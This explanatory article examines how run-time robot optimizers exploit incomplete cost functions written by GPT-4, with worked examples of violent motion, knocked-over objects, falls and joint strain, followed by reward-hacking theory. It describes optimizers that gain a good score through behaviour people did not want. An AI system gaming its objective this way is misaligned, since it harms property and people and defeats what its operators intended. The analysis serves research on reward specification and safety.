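# How run-time optimizers exploit flawed robot costs written by language models

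## How a cost written by a language model becomes robot motion

A robot that takes orders in ordinary language needs some way of turning a sentence such as "open the drawer" into commands for its motors. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, cope well with the sentence and poorly with the motors, because motor commands differ from one machine to the next and seldom appear in the text on which the models train. Some roboticists therefore put a formula between the two. The language model writes a cost function, which gives each possible motion a number, lower being better. A second program, the run-time optimizer, then searches for low-cost motions while the robot is operating. (Many papers reverse the sign, so that higher is better, and speak of a reward. The content is the same.)

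This arrangement spares engineers from having to program or train a drawer-opening skill beforehand. It also makes the robot's behaviour depend on a formula that may have been written only seconds earlier. A cost is misspecified if its best-scoring motion is not the motion the person wanted. An optimizer exploits such a cost when it reaches a good score through behaviour that is worse by the intended standard, such as opening the drawer but knocking a glass to the floor and breaking it.

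### From the sentence to the code

*Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of this kind from Google DeepMind. The paper includes the system's prompts, samples of the code it generated and its list of cost terms, so a reader can follow the drawer command through each step. The researchers ran the system in simulation on a four-legged robot with 12 joints and on an arm and hand with 27, and they tried a version on a real arm. They used GPT-4 as the language model throughout.

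The command first goes into a prompt called the Motion Descriptor, which contains a form with blanks for GPT-4 to fill in. The form for the hand has a line for the object the palm should approach and a line for two objects that should end up close together. Optional lines cover rotating an object, lifting it to a given height, and opening or closing a drawer or a faucet. For "open the drawer", a sensible completed form specifies that the palm should be near the drawer handle and the drawer should be open.

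A second prompt, the Reward Coder, then has GPT-4 translate the completed form into Python, using only a handful of functions that the engineers wrote in advance. Leaving aside comments and an import line, the published code for the drawer is four lines long:

```
reset_reward()
set_l2_distance_reward("palm", "drawer_handle")
set_joint_fraction_reward("drawer", 1)
execute_plan()
```

The second line lowers the cost as the palm nears the handle. The third line lowers it as the drawer opens, with 1 meaning fully open.

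The form is useful. When Yu and colleagues removed the Motion Descriptor and gave commands straight to the Reward Coder, the generated code often omitted the palm and scored only the drawer. That cost is correct in a sense, since an open drawer still scores best, but it gives the search almost no guidance because, while the hand is far away, every small movement leaves the drawer shut and the score unchanged.

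The prompts also steer GPT-4 towards short costs, with instructions to drop any optional line that the task does not need and to assume that the robot is "capable of doing anything". The prompt for the four-legged robot adds that a good low-level controller will maintain balance as long as the pose is reasonable. The Reward Coder prompt for the hand adds that the code need not cover extras such as stopping the robot. These are reasonable ways to get tidy, working code, but they also mean that a consideration cannot enter the cost if the person did not mention it and the form has no line for it.

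The same sentence can also yield different costs. For "turn on the faucet", Yu and colleagues print two samples from the full system. Both have the goals of bringing the palm to the faucet handle and opening the valve, and one adds the goal of turning the handle by 90 degrees.

### The formula and its menu of terms

Each function call switches on one ingredient of the cost, a cost term. Yu and colleagues combine the terms in a weighted sum, which they write as a reward:

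$$R(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}) = -\sum_{i=0}^{M} w_i \cdot \mathbf{n}_i\big(r_i(\mathbf{s}, \mathbf{a}, \psi_i)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and $\mathbf{a}$ is the action. The residual $r_i$ measures how far some quantity is from its target $\psi_i$ and is zero at the target. The function $\mathbf{n}_i$ turns that gap into a nonnegative number (in the experiments, by squaring it). The weight $w_i$ sets how much the term counts. Without the minus sign, the formula is a cost.

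With the default weights that the paper lists, the four lines of drawer code amount to roughly

$$c = 5\,\lVert \mathbf{p}_{\text{palm}} - \mathbf{p}_{\text{handle}} \rVert^2 + 10\,(q - 1)^2$$

where $q$ runs from 0 for a shut drawer to 1 for an open one and distances are in metres. A palm 40 centimetres from the handle of a shut drawer costs 5 × 0.16 + 10 = 10.8. Reaching the handle brings the cost down only to 10. Pulling the drawer halfway, with the palm still on the handle, brings it to 2.5, and opening it fully brings it to 0. A glass standing on the drawer's edge appears nowhere in the sum.

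The full menu of terms is short. Each entry below measures a gap between a quantity and its target.

| Robot | Cost term | Default weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Horizontal position of the body | 0.3 |
| Four-legged | Height of the body | 1.0 |
| Four-legged | Yaw (heading), pitch, roll | 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 |
| Four-legged | Forward, sideways and turning speed | 0.1 each |
| Four-legged | Position of each foot: forward, sideways, vertical | 1, 1, 2 |
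| Arm and hand | Distance between two objects, the palm included | 5 |
| Arm and hand | Horizontal position of an object | 5 |
| Arm and hand | Height of an object | 10 |
| Arm and hand | Orientation of an object | none printed |
| Arm and hand | Opening of a drawer or faucet | 10 |

(The paper swaps the names of the formulas for an object's horizontal position and its height, apparently by mistake.) For walking, the code can also make a foot's target rise and fall as a clipped sine wave, with a chosen height, frequency and timing relative to the other feet.

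According to the paper's main text, the language model sets both the targets and the weights in this formula, but the functions in the prompts mostly expose the targets. Engineers chose the default weights so that the terms would have about the same magnitude, and the appendix says that the Reward Coder may set a weight to zero to disable a term. The language model's mistakes in this system will therefore usually be missing terms, unnecessary terms or wrong targets, and rarely a bad balance between terms. Yu and Xia (2023) explain in *Language to rewards for robotic skill synthesis*, Google's plain-language account of the project, that the model was restricted because language models still had trouble writing a correct reward from scratch, and a user would have had to understand the code to fix it.

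The published tables contain no term for contact with other objects, torque (the turning force at a joint), jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, high in abrupt motions) or nearness to a joint's limit. A running copy of the system may include terms that the tables omit. The prompt describes `reset_reward()` as a return to "default values", which could include background terms, and the builders added a penalty on speed for the real arm. A simulator can also model physical effects that the cost leaves out. It can compute a collision in full detail, or stop a joint at the end of its range, without adding anything to the score.

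Later in the same demonstration, with the drawer open, the user has the hand put an apple inside, then asks it to release the apple and move away. The new code resets the earlier cost terms and sets only one, the distance between the palm and its resting position. Going by the published terms, neither the apple's place nor the drawer's opening affects the score from then on, so a hand that swept the apple out on its way to rest would have scored just as well as one that left it inside. Yu and colleagues present the sequence as a working example and report no mishap.

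### From the code to the motion

To compare motions before making them, the optimizer has to predict them. It does so with a dynamics model, the simulator or set of equations that works out what a given action will do. One simulated run of a candidate action sequence is a rollout. The horizon, $H$ steps long, is how far ahead the rollout extends. The score of a plan is the cost at every step of its rollout, added up:

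$$J(\mathbf{a}_{1:H}) = \sum_{t=0}^{H} c(\mathbf{s}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)$$

If the outcome is partly random, the optimizer uses the expected value of this sum. It ignores anything that would happen after the horizon, unless the designer adds a final term to represent it.

Model predictive control, or MPC, repeats this calculation continually. The robot reads its current state, the optimizer plans up to the horizon, and the robot executes only the first part of the plan. The cycle then repeats from the robot's new state. Yu and colleagues used MuJoCo MPC, an open-source tool introduced by Howell and colleagues in 2022, which uses the MuJoCo physics simulator as its dynamics model. Frequent replanning helps a robot recover when what happens differs from the prediction. It also lets a user watch the robot move, type a correction and see the robot respond to a new cost.

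Reinforcement learning, which Yu and colleagues mention as an alternative, would use the same formula to train a policy, a function that maps what the robot senses to actions and stays fixed after training. Engineers can test the policy in many situations before using it. In MPC, the optimizer uses the cost to compute the motion a fraction of a second at a time as the robot moves, so there is no fixed policy to test beforehand.

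MuJoCo MPC offers several optimizers, which differ in how they pick the next plan. The simplest is predictive sampling. It makes many copies of the plan kept from the previous cycle and adds random noise to each. It then simulates these copies and the original plan, and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. The robot executes the beginning of the chosen plan, and the cycle repeats. The inventors meant the method as a teaching baseline but found it surprisingly competitive with established algorithms.

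The second method, iLQG (iterative linear-quadratic-Gaussian control), uses calculus where predictive sampling uses chance. It rolls out the current plan once, then approximates the problem around the resulting path: the dynamics as linear and the cost as quadratic, that is, bowl-shaped. For a problem of that form an exact solution exists. The algorithm works backwards from the horizon and computes for each moment an adjustment $\mathbf{k}_t$ to the planned action and a matrix $\mathbf{K}_t$ that corrects for drift. The new action is

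$$\mathbf{a}_t^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{a}_t + \beta\,\mathbf{k}_t + \mathbf{K}_t\,(\mathbf{s}_t^{\text{new}} - \mathbf{s}_t)$$

where $\beta$ is a step size. The algorithm rolls out the new plan, shrinks $\beta$ if the true cost has failed to fall, and repeats. The method needs a cost with well-behaved derivatives, which is why the formula above calls for a function $\mathbf{n}_i$ that is twice differentiable. Yu and colleagues used iLQG for the four-legged robot, because it gives smoother and more accurate actions. They used predictive sampling for the hand, because random search copes better with a cost that changes in jumps, as it tends to do when fingers make and break contact.

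Model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, played no part in their system, but robotics researchers use it widely. Like predictive sampling it rolls out many noisy versions of one plan. It then blends them all instead of keeping a single winner. In the form given by *Real-Time, Energy-Efficient, Sampling-Based Optimal Control via FPGA Acceleration* (2026), with $\varepsilon$ written for the noise, the update is

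$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha_k\, \varepsilon_t^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\exp(-J_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} \exp(-J_j/\lambda)}$$

where $u_t$ is the planned action at time $t$, $K$ is the number of rollouts, $J_k$ is the total cost of rollout $k$, and $\lambda$ is a positive number called the temperature. Suppose three rollouts cost 10, 11 and 14. At $\lambda = 1$ their shares of the blend are about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. At $\lambda = 10$ they are 39, 35 and 26 per cent, close to a plain average. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the first rollout takes practically everything, and MPPI behaves much like predictive sampling.

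Only differences in cost affect these shares. *Control of Legged Robots using Model Predictive Optimized Path Integral* (2025) subtracts the lowest cost from all the others before taking exponentials, which leaves the shares unchanged because the common factor cancels. A consideration missing from the cost therefore cannot affect the blend. If rollout 1 breaks a glass and rollout 2 does not, and the cost has no term for glasses, rollout 1 still gets 72 per cent.

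The exponential has a justification beyond convenience. Williams, Drews and colleagues (2017), in *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control*, start from a base distribution $p$ over action sequences, usually what the machine would do under noise alone. They then look for the distribution $q$ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[S(V)] + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

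$S(V)$ is the cost of the states that an action sequence $V$ leads to, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q$ departs from $p$. The best choice of $q$ is provably $q^*(V) \propto \exp(-S(V)/\lambda)\,p(V)$, which MPPI's weights approximate using samples. On this reading, $\lambda$ sets the penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour. As it falls, the optimizer departs further to get a lower score. The temperature $\lambda$ and the number of samples together set the search strength, which is how strongly the optimizer favours the best-scoring plans.

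(The vocabulary can trip a reader up. Williams and colleagues call $\lambda$ the "inverse temperature", while the two more recent papers call the same symbol the temperature. In all three, a small $\lambda$ means a strong preference for the best plan.)

MPPI needs no derivatives, so it accepts costs with sudden jumps. Williams and colleagues relied on this to keep a one-fifth-scale car on a dirt track at high speed, replanning 40 times a second. It also makes MPPI a good fit for code written by a language model, which may well contain if-statements that iLQG would handle badly.

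### Four causes of a bad motion

When the robot does something nobody wanted, the cost is one of several possible causes. For example, a robot hand told to open a drawer might fail or open it badly.

The robot may have misjudged where things were. In simulation, Yu and colleagues had exact positions. On the real arm, an object detector found the item in a camera image. Software then collected the depth measurements for that part of the image, discarded outliers, fitted a box around the rest and passed the box to the simulator as the object's location. A printed marker gave the table's position. If the box is three centimetres to the left of the handle, the fingers will miss the handle, and no change to the cost will help.

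The dynamics model may be wrong. If the simulated drawer slides freely but the real one sticks, a plan that scores well in simulation can fail on the real robot. A strong optimizer makes this worse because it can find plans that score well only because of an error in the simulator. This resembles exploitation of a flawed cost, but the error is in the dynamics model, so the fix is to improve that model.

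The optimizer may fail to find the minimum. Before large language models wrote planner costs as code, Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2022), in *Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback*, trained a neural network to convert a correction such as "go slower" into an extra cost, which they added to the task's own cost and to a base cost covering collisions and joint limits. Their planner, which minimized the straight-line distance to a goal, failed 6.4 per cent of the time. They note that it can get stuck in local minima, where every small change of plan raises the cost. Reaching the goal would have had a lower cost than staying stuck, so the search was at fault. But if the way round an obstacle takes longer than the horizon, staying put may be the lowest-cost plan available to the optimizer, and the fault then lies in what the designer gave it to minimize.

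The remaining cause is the cost itself, the only one of the four that amounts to exploitation. The test is to score the robot's motion and the motion the person wanted, using the stated formula, an accurate model and the true positions. If the robot's unwanted motion has an equal or lower total cost, the cost is misspecified; otherwise, the fault lies elsewhere. The drawer formula is misspecified by this test. It adds 10 for every step the drawer stays shut, so a violent yank that opens the drawer at once gets a lower total than a gentle pull that takes two seconds. A sharper camera, a more accurate simulator or a more thorough search would make the yank more reliable.

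## How missing terms lead to contact, jerky motion, falls and strain at joint limits

Like the yank on the drawer, other physical failures happen because the cost omits something people care about. The worked examples below use invented numbers. In most of them, a hand starts 0.5 m from an apple, and the cost is 5 times the squared distance between the two, summed over ten steps of 0.1 s.

### Violent motion

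A hand that approaches at a steady 0.25 m/s is 0.475 m from the apple after the first step and 0.25 m from it after the tenth. Its total cost is

$$5\sum_{k=1}^{10}(0.5-0.025k)^2 \approx 6.83$$

A hand that moves at 1 m/s arrives after five steps and stays there, at a cost of

$$5\,(0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2) = 1.50$$

The fast plan has a much lower cost, and a plan at 2 m/s would have a cost of only 0.50. Nobody asked the robot to move fast, but the lowest-cost plan is the fastest one that the simulated motors allow, as with the drawer.

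The obvious fix is to penalize speed. Suppose each step above 0.3 m/s (the threshold Yu and colleagues chose for their real robot's hand) adds $w$ times the squared speed to the cost. The plan at 1 m/s has five such steps, so its cost becomes $1.50 + 5w$, and the slow plan has the lower cost once $w$ exceeds about 1.07.

An optimizer, however, compares far more than two plans. It can also vary the speed from one step to the next:

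| Plan | Cost with no speed term | Cost with $w = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Steady 0.25 m/s | 6.83 | 6.83 |
| Steady 0.3 m/s | 5.98 | 5.98 |
| 1 m/s until the hand reaches the apple | 1.50 | 9.00 |
| One step at 1 m/s, then 0.3 m/s | 3.88 | 5.38 |

With a weight that seemed more than high enough, the optimizer picks a plan that lunges for a tenth of a second and then coasts. Raising the weight eliminates this plan too, but eliminating gentler lunges takes a still higher weight. The problem with a lunge is its abrupt change of speed, which jerk measures and the speed term does not. Estimated from the speeds at successive steps, the peak jerk is 170 m/s³ for the lunge and 30 m/s³ for the steady approach at 0.3 m/s, so a term that penalized squared jerk would easily separate them.

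Jerky motion can come from the planner's sampling as well as from the cost, because the random action sequences that MPPI tries are rough. In *STORM*, Bhardwaj, Sundaralingam and colleagues (2021) built an MPPI-type planner for a seven-joint Franka arm and fitted smooth curves through the sampled accelerations before scoring them. In simulation, jerk stayed low as the planner sampled more sequences, but the arm's top joint speed rose. Smoothing the candidates can therefore remove jerk, but a more thorough search still finds faster motions among them.

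### Unwanted contact

Now stand a cup halfway along the straight line to the apple, and let the hand move at 1 m/s. The direct plan knocks the cup over and still costs about 1.50. To go round, the hand could travel 0.3 m off to one side, turn through a right angle and travel the remaining 0.4 m, which keeps it about 15 cm from the cup's centre. That takes seven steps instead of five and costs

$$5\,(0.20+0.17+0.16+0.09+0.04+0.01) = 3.35$$

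With no contact term, the collision is cheaper by 1.85. (The direct plan would cost more if the obstacle were heavy enough to stop the hand, since the hand would then stay far from the apple. A cost based on distance alone therefore gives walls a wide berth by accident, and gives light, breakable things none.)

A soft penalty adds an amount $P$ to the cost of any plan that touches the cup. At $P = 1$, the direct plan has a total cost of 2.50 and the hand still hits the cup. At $P = 2$, the direct plan's cost rises to 3.50, so the hand goes around the cup. The break-even penalty is 1.85, the extra cost of the detour, which does not depend on how much anyone values the cup. If the weight on distance rises from 5 to 10, that extra cost rises to 3.70 and a penalty of 2 no longer prevents contact.

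Slowing the hand has a similar effect. At 0.5 m/s, the total cost over the ten steps is 3.56 for the direct plan and 7.06 for the detour, a difference of 3.50. A speed limit added to prevent violent motion can therefore make the collision the lowest-cost plan again. A language model or an engineer who adjusts one term has to reconsider the others.

Some costs charge for how far the robot intrudes on a forbidden zone instead of charging a lump sum. These have a weakness of their own. Let $x$ be the depth of intrusion, let the task cost fall by $g$ for each unit of depth, and let the penalty be $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}x^2$. The optimizer then minimizes

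$$\tfrac{\sigma}{2}x^2 - g x, \qquad \text{which is lowest at } x = \frac{g}{\sigma}$$

A larger weight $\sigma$ shrinks the intrusion but never removes it, because the first millimetre is almost free.

*ToMPC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives figures showing the effect in a simulation where a Franka arm had to move past a ball while staying at least 20 mm away. One planner used a penalty of this quadratic form, and another used a hard constraint, which excludes any plan that brings the arm closer than 20 mm, whatever the plan's other merits.

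| Method | Penalty weight | Closest approach | Intrusion into the 20 mm zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft penalty | 2 | 1.4 mm | 18.6 mm |
| Soft penalty | 3 | 6.0 mm | 14.0 mm |
| Soft penalty | 10 | 15.1 mm | 4.9 mm |
| Hard constraint (three horizons) | none | 20.5 to 22.9 mm | none |

A fivefold increase in weight cut the intrusion to about a quarter, close to what the formula predicts. The arm never touched the ball, but with the lowest weight it came within 1.5 millimetres, and a camera could misjudge the ball's position by more than that. Jia and colleagues warn that raising the weight further can interfere with the task and make the system unstable. Their comparison changed both the solver and the type of rule, so it does not fully isolate the effect of the rule, though the solver used with the penalty could not have enforced a hard limit on position.

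Soft penalties can be enough to prevent self-collision. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave their simulated arm five targets that it could reach only by colliding with itself. The arm spent 2,730 timesteps in collision when the self-collision weight was zero, and none when the weight was 50 or more. At those higher weights it stopped short of the targets, which is presumably what a person would want.

Hard constraints cause problems too. A constraint that activates suddenly can make a joint's acceleration jump, as *Tri-Space Operational Control of Redundant Multilink and Hybrid Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (2026) points out, so a constraint meant to prevent collisions can cause jerky motion. There may also be no plan that satisfies every constraint. A blanket ban on contact would make most manipulation impossible, because a hand cannot open a drawer without touching the handle. Whoever writes the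 rule has to allow contact with the handle but not with the glass, and the rule cannot protect a glass that is missing from the robot's model of the scene.

### Falls and short horizons

In the first two failures a quantity was missing from the cost. A fall can also happen because a stretch of time is missing.

Suppose a four-legged robot has to stand up on its hind legs. Its torso must rise from 0.3 m to 0.65 m, the cost at each step is the squared gap to the target height, and the optimizer looks ten steps of 0.05 s ahead. A controlled rise of 3.5 cm per step has a total cost of 0.35. A lunge at twice that speed reaches full height after five steps and has a total cost of 0.15. Suppose the lunge also leaves the robot tipping over, so that it hits the ground just after those ten steps and lies there with its torso at 0.1 m. The optimizer scores only the first half-second, so it picks the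 lunge. Over a full second, the lunge's total cost would be about 3.17, and the controlled rise's would still be 0.35.

Replanning helps only if the robot can still recover when the fall first comes within the planning horizon. A robot that is already tipping quickly may have no good plan, and the optimizer will then pick the least bad way of falling.

A designer can lengthen the horizon, which takes more computation per cycle, or add a term that penalizes early signs of danger. For the lunge, that term could penalize how fast the torso tips. The terms that Yu and colleagues published for the four-legged robot include pitch and roll angles but not how fast they change. For the Franka arm, Bhardwaj and colleagues added a "stop" term, which penalizes any joint speed too high for the joint to halt before the horizon ends. If a joint can slow by at most 2 rad/s each second and 0.5 s of the horizon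 remains, the speed limit is 1 rad/s. When they gave the term a low weight, the simulated arm oscillated around its goal.

The cost in the standing example ranks the two motions correctly if the score covers enough time, so it is not misspecified when judged by total cost over the whole task. It still misleads the optimizer. For anyone who checks a cost by reading it, this raises the question of whether a formula that describes exactly what the person wants can still produce bad behaviour.

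Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, show that it can. They worked with a simulated self-driving car and a "true" cost, a weighted sum of terms for collisions, leaving the road, straying from the lane and missing a target speed. The car's MPC planner looked 5 steps ahead in tasks that lasted 15 or 20. They then searched for a surrogate, a cost with the same ingredients but different weights, that would make the planner behave better *by the true cost*. In symbols, with $\theta$ the true weights and $u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')$ the action that the planner takes when it minimizes a cost with weights $\theta'$, they looked for

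$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} C_\theta\big(x_t, u_t^{\text{MPC}}(\theta')\big)\right]$$

An evolutionary search algorithm tried 85 sets of weights. For each set, the planner ran the whole task and the researchers added up the true cost of the result.

In the first scenario, a slow vehicle blocks the car's lane. Changing lanes is better over the full task, but the penalty for crossing the lane line comes immediately, while most of the benefit comes after the fifth step. The planner that minimized the true cost therefore slowed the car and kept it in its lane. The surrogate cost penalized driving in the centre of the lane, which isn't bad in itself, and this was enough to make the car change lanes. The true cost of the drive fell by 86 per cent.

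Two other scenarios involved different weaknesses of MPC. In one, the planner searched only near its starting plan and missed the option of braking to let another car pass; the surrogate cut the true cost by 24 per cent. In the other, the planner chose a lane too early because it did not account for being able to replan once the car ahead had committed itself; the surrogate cut the true cost by 49 per cent.

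The usual remedy for a short horizon is a terminal cost, which estimates the cost of everything after the last planned step. Jain and colleagues trained one for the blocked-lane scenario, and it reduced the true cost by 60 per cent. Combining it with the surrogate reduced the true cost by 80 per cent. They conclude that the two methods complement each other, but the surrogate alone achieved a larger reduction of 86 per cent, assuming that all three figures share a baseline.

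The scenarios were built to expose these weaknesses, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a correct cost fails in ordinary use. The surrogates also look odd to a human reader. In the second scenario, the surrogate performs better than the true cost even though it penalizes collisions less. That worked in the situation the search had tuned it for, but I would not want to use it on a busier road. In the third scenario, surrogates tuned on fewer than five starting positions often did worse than the true cost on new positions.

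A language model can therefore translate a request faithfully and still write a poor cost. A good cost also depends on the planner's horizon and search method, which the person giving the order doesn't know and the prompt may not describe. Testing 85 candidate costs in simulation is a remedy, but it takes time that a robot waiting to act on a new command may not have.

### Strain at joint limits

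To fix the position and orientation of a hand takes six numbers. An arm with seven joints therefore has one to spare, and its elbow can swing through an arc while the hand stays still, much as a person's can with a palm flat on a table. Roboticists call such an arm redundant. If $\dot{\mathbf{q}}$ is the list of joint speeds, the hand's velocity is $\mathbf{J}\dot{\mathbf{q}}$, where the matrix $\mathbf{J}$ is the Jacobian. The matrix

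$$\mathbf{N} = \mathbf{I} - \mathbf{J}^{\top}(\mathbf{J}\mathbf{J}^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{J}$$

satisfies $\mathbf{J}\mathbf{N} = \mathbf{J} - \mathbf{J} = 0$. Joint speeds of the form $\mathbf{N}\mathbf{z}$ thus leave the hand where it is, whatever $\mathbf{z}$ may be. These motions make up the null space, and a cost that depends only on the hand stays constant along them. A cost on the palm's position alone, such as the distance term in the drawer code, uses three numbers and leaves a seven-joint arm four spare directions.

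Such a cost neither pushes the elbow towards its stop nor keeps it away, so something else determines the posture. *Higher-Order Kinematic Derivatives for Aspect-Preserving Real-Time Numerical Inverse Kinematics* (2026) explains that in one common family of solvers, which compute joint angles from a desired hand pose, the posture depends on the initial guess, so the same hand pose can produce different postures on different occasions. Random noise can have a similar effect in a sampling planner.

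A small difference in cost can also decide which plan the optimizer picks. In the apple example, suppose two plans reach the apple at 1 m/s, one with the elbow in mid-range and the other with the elbow hard against its stop. If the plan with the elbow at its stop brings the hand 1 cm closer at the second step, its cost is 1.47 against 1.50, so the optimizer picks it. A term like the one in Bhardwaj and colleagues penalizes the distance by which a joint enters the outer tenth of its range. For a joint with a range of 300 degrees, five steps at the stop would add about 2.6 times the term's weight, so a weight of 0.012 is enough to reverse the choice.

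Harder targets need much larger weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues sent their simulated arm to ten targets, changed only the weight on the joint-limit term, and counted the timesteps in which a joint was in violation of its limits:

| Weight on joint limits | Timesteps in violation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,624 |
| 50 | 218 |
| 100 | 49 |
| 500 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

This is close to a direct test of a missing term because the planner, arm and targets stayed the same. However, engineers wrote the cost, so the experiment does not show how often a language model would omit the term.

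The result also depends on the dynamics model. The one in that planner adds up accelerations to get speeds and positions, so a predicted joint can pass through its stop. Physics simulators do include the stops. According to MuJoCo's documentation, its solver treats a joint limit as a frictionless contact. Genesis World's *Rigid constraint model* describes a similar method, which solves for limits and contacts together and allows small violations to keep the simulation stable.

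A simulated stop adds nothing to the cost, so a plan can even use it for support. If the cost also has no term for effort, a motor can press a joint against the stop throughout the task without penalty. The simulated joint does not wear out, but a real one has gears and bearings that take the load.

Roboticists have long had ways to keep joints away from their limits. Charbonneau, Nori and Pucci (2016), in *On-line Joint Limit Avoidance for Torque Controlled Robots by Joint Space Parametrization*, describe a widely used method that pushes joints away from their limits using only null-space motion, which does not disturb the hand. *CRISP* (2025), a set of controllers for robot arms, offers a secondary task that holds the joints near a resting posture. These methods work while the arm has spare degrees of freedom. If the hand can reach its target only by taking a joint to its limit, null-space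 motion cannot prevent this. *Toward Interaction Dynamics* (2026) therefore adds a final filter on the motor commands that takes priority over the softer terms.

### Why a language model leaves these terms out

Robot engineers routinely write cost terms to guard against all four failures. The cost used by Bhardwaj and colleagues has six terms. One covers the requested task of bringing the hand to a given pose. The other five cover stopping in time, joint limits, postures from which the hand cannot move freely, self-collisions, and collisions with the surroundings.

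People giving a robot orders mention only the goal. Yu and colleagues tested their robot arm and hand with eight instructions, including "Open the drawer", "Turn on the faucet" and requests to touch, lift, move or flip an object. None mentions force, speed or things to avoid. The tests for success also check only the goal. The drawer has to be fully open, and a lifted object has to stay above 0.4 m for a second, so a run that broke a glass on the way would have counted as a success.

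A language model might supply what the person left unsaid, since its training text includes plenty about glasses and how they break. In this system it could not, because it had to choose from a fixed menu with no term for the glass, and a more capable model would face the same restriction. If the model could write its own terms, it could add one for the glass, but it would also have to choose a weight. The right weight depends on how much a detour would worsen the other terms, which the model has not computed.

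## What theory says about searching hard against a flawed cost

An engineer who notices that the drawer cost has no term for the glass can add one, but no cost will ever include everything a person cares about. It therefore matters whether an incomplete cost can be safe to optimize. The papers on this question work with rewards instead of costs, so higher scores are better in this section.

### Whether any incomplete score is safe

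Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare behaviours, by which they mean rules for choosing an action in each state. (Their word is "policy", but the rule need not come from training.) Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the total true reward that a behaviour $\pi$ earns on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ the total stated reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two behaviours $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

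$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

In words, the stated reward ranks $\pi$ above $\pi'$, and the true reward ranks them the other way round.

Suppose an open drawer is worth 1 to a person and an unbroken glass is worth 5, but the stated reward counts only the drawer. Opening the drawer and breaking the glass scores 1 on both the stated and the true reward. Leaving both alone scores 0 on the stated reward and 5 on the true one. The two rewards rank these outcomes in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable.

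The conflict disappears if the glass is replaced with a plastic cup, keeping the cup upright is worth 0.5, and the robot either opens the drawer or leaves it shut, with nothing in between. Any behaviour that opens the drawer is then truly worth at least 1, and any that leaves it shut is worth at most 0.5. Skalse and colleagues find the same pattern with a cleaning robot, where leaving things out of the reward is harmless if together they matter less than any single thing left in.

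The conflict returns, however, because robots succeed only some of the time. A behaviour that opens the drawer 60 per cent of the time and always knocks the cup over has a stated value and a true value of 0.6. One that opens the drawer 50 per cent of the time and never touches the cup has a lower stated value, 0.5, but a higher true value, 1.0.

This is an instance of the paper's main theorem. If the robot can choose among all behaviours, including those that act partly at random, then two rewards avoid conflict only if they rank every behaviour identically or if one of them gives every behaviour the same value. The proof is short for robots that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose two rewards never conflict and neither gives every behaviour the same value. Then some behaviour is best by both rewards, and another is worst by both. Let the robot follow the best with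 probability $x$ and the worst otherwise. As $x$ rises from 0 to 1, the total under each reward rises steadily from its minimum to its maximum, so this mixture has the same true reward as any given behaviour $\pi$ at some $x = \alpha$, and the same stated reward as $\pi$ at some $x = \beta$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\beta$, setting $x$ halfway between them gives more true reward than $\pi$ but less stated reward, which is a conflict. If $\alpha$ is greater, it gives less true reward but more stated reward, which is also a conflict. So $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ for every behaviour, and the two rankings are identical.

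Skalse and colleagues extend the result to robots without memory. They also show that it still holds if one considers only behaviours that score close to the maximum, or only those that are nearly deterministic.

A robot planner does not quite fit the theorem, because the proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas joint angles and torques vary continuously. That gap is probably minor, since one could round every angle and torque to a fine grid. A more serious gap is that the theorem establishes only that a conflict exists somewhere. The conflict may be tiny or involve behaviours the planner would never evaluate, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They also prove that for almost any finite set of behaviours, some simplified reward is free of conflict. A planner that compares 256 plans at a time chooses from a finite set,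 but it draws a new set each cycle, and a language model cannot identify which simplification would be safe for all of them.

Freedom from conflict also doesn't rule out bad plans, because the definition ignores ties. In the version with the cup and no randomness, opening the drawer gently and opening it while knocking the cup over have the same stated value. The stated reward therefore counts as free of conflict, but the planner may still knock over the cup.

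Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and validating that policy before deployment. A planner that receives its cost seconds before the robot moves has no such stage. They also suggest restricting what the robot can do or limiting how hard it optimizes.

### Flawed scores and flawed simulators

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts cases of reward hacking into those where the score was wrong and those where the environment had a bug or gap, and calls the boundary between them fuzzy. A robot planner's environment is its dynamics model, and exploiting errors in that model resembles exploiting a flawed cost.

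Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, make the comparison between dynamics errors and reward errors exact. They keep the reward fixed, vary the dynamics, and call two dynamics models *exploitable* if some behaviour scores higher than another under one model but lower under the other. They then prove that whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two behaviours, some wrong reward reverses it in the correct simulator. That reward is positive for states and actions that the worse behaviour visits more often than the better one, and negative for those it visits less often.

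The converse is false. Suppose the true reward is given for pressing one button and the stated reward for pressing another. The rewards conflict, but no error in the dynamics could produce the same conflict, because neither reward depends on what happens after the press. Perfecting a simulator can therefore leave flaws in the cost uncorrected. The result also means that a bad choice of motion alone doesn't show whether the cost or the simulator caused it, which is why the test for a misspecified cost requires an accurate model.

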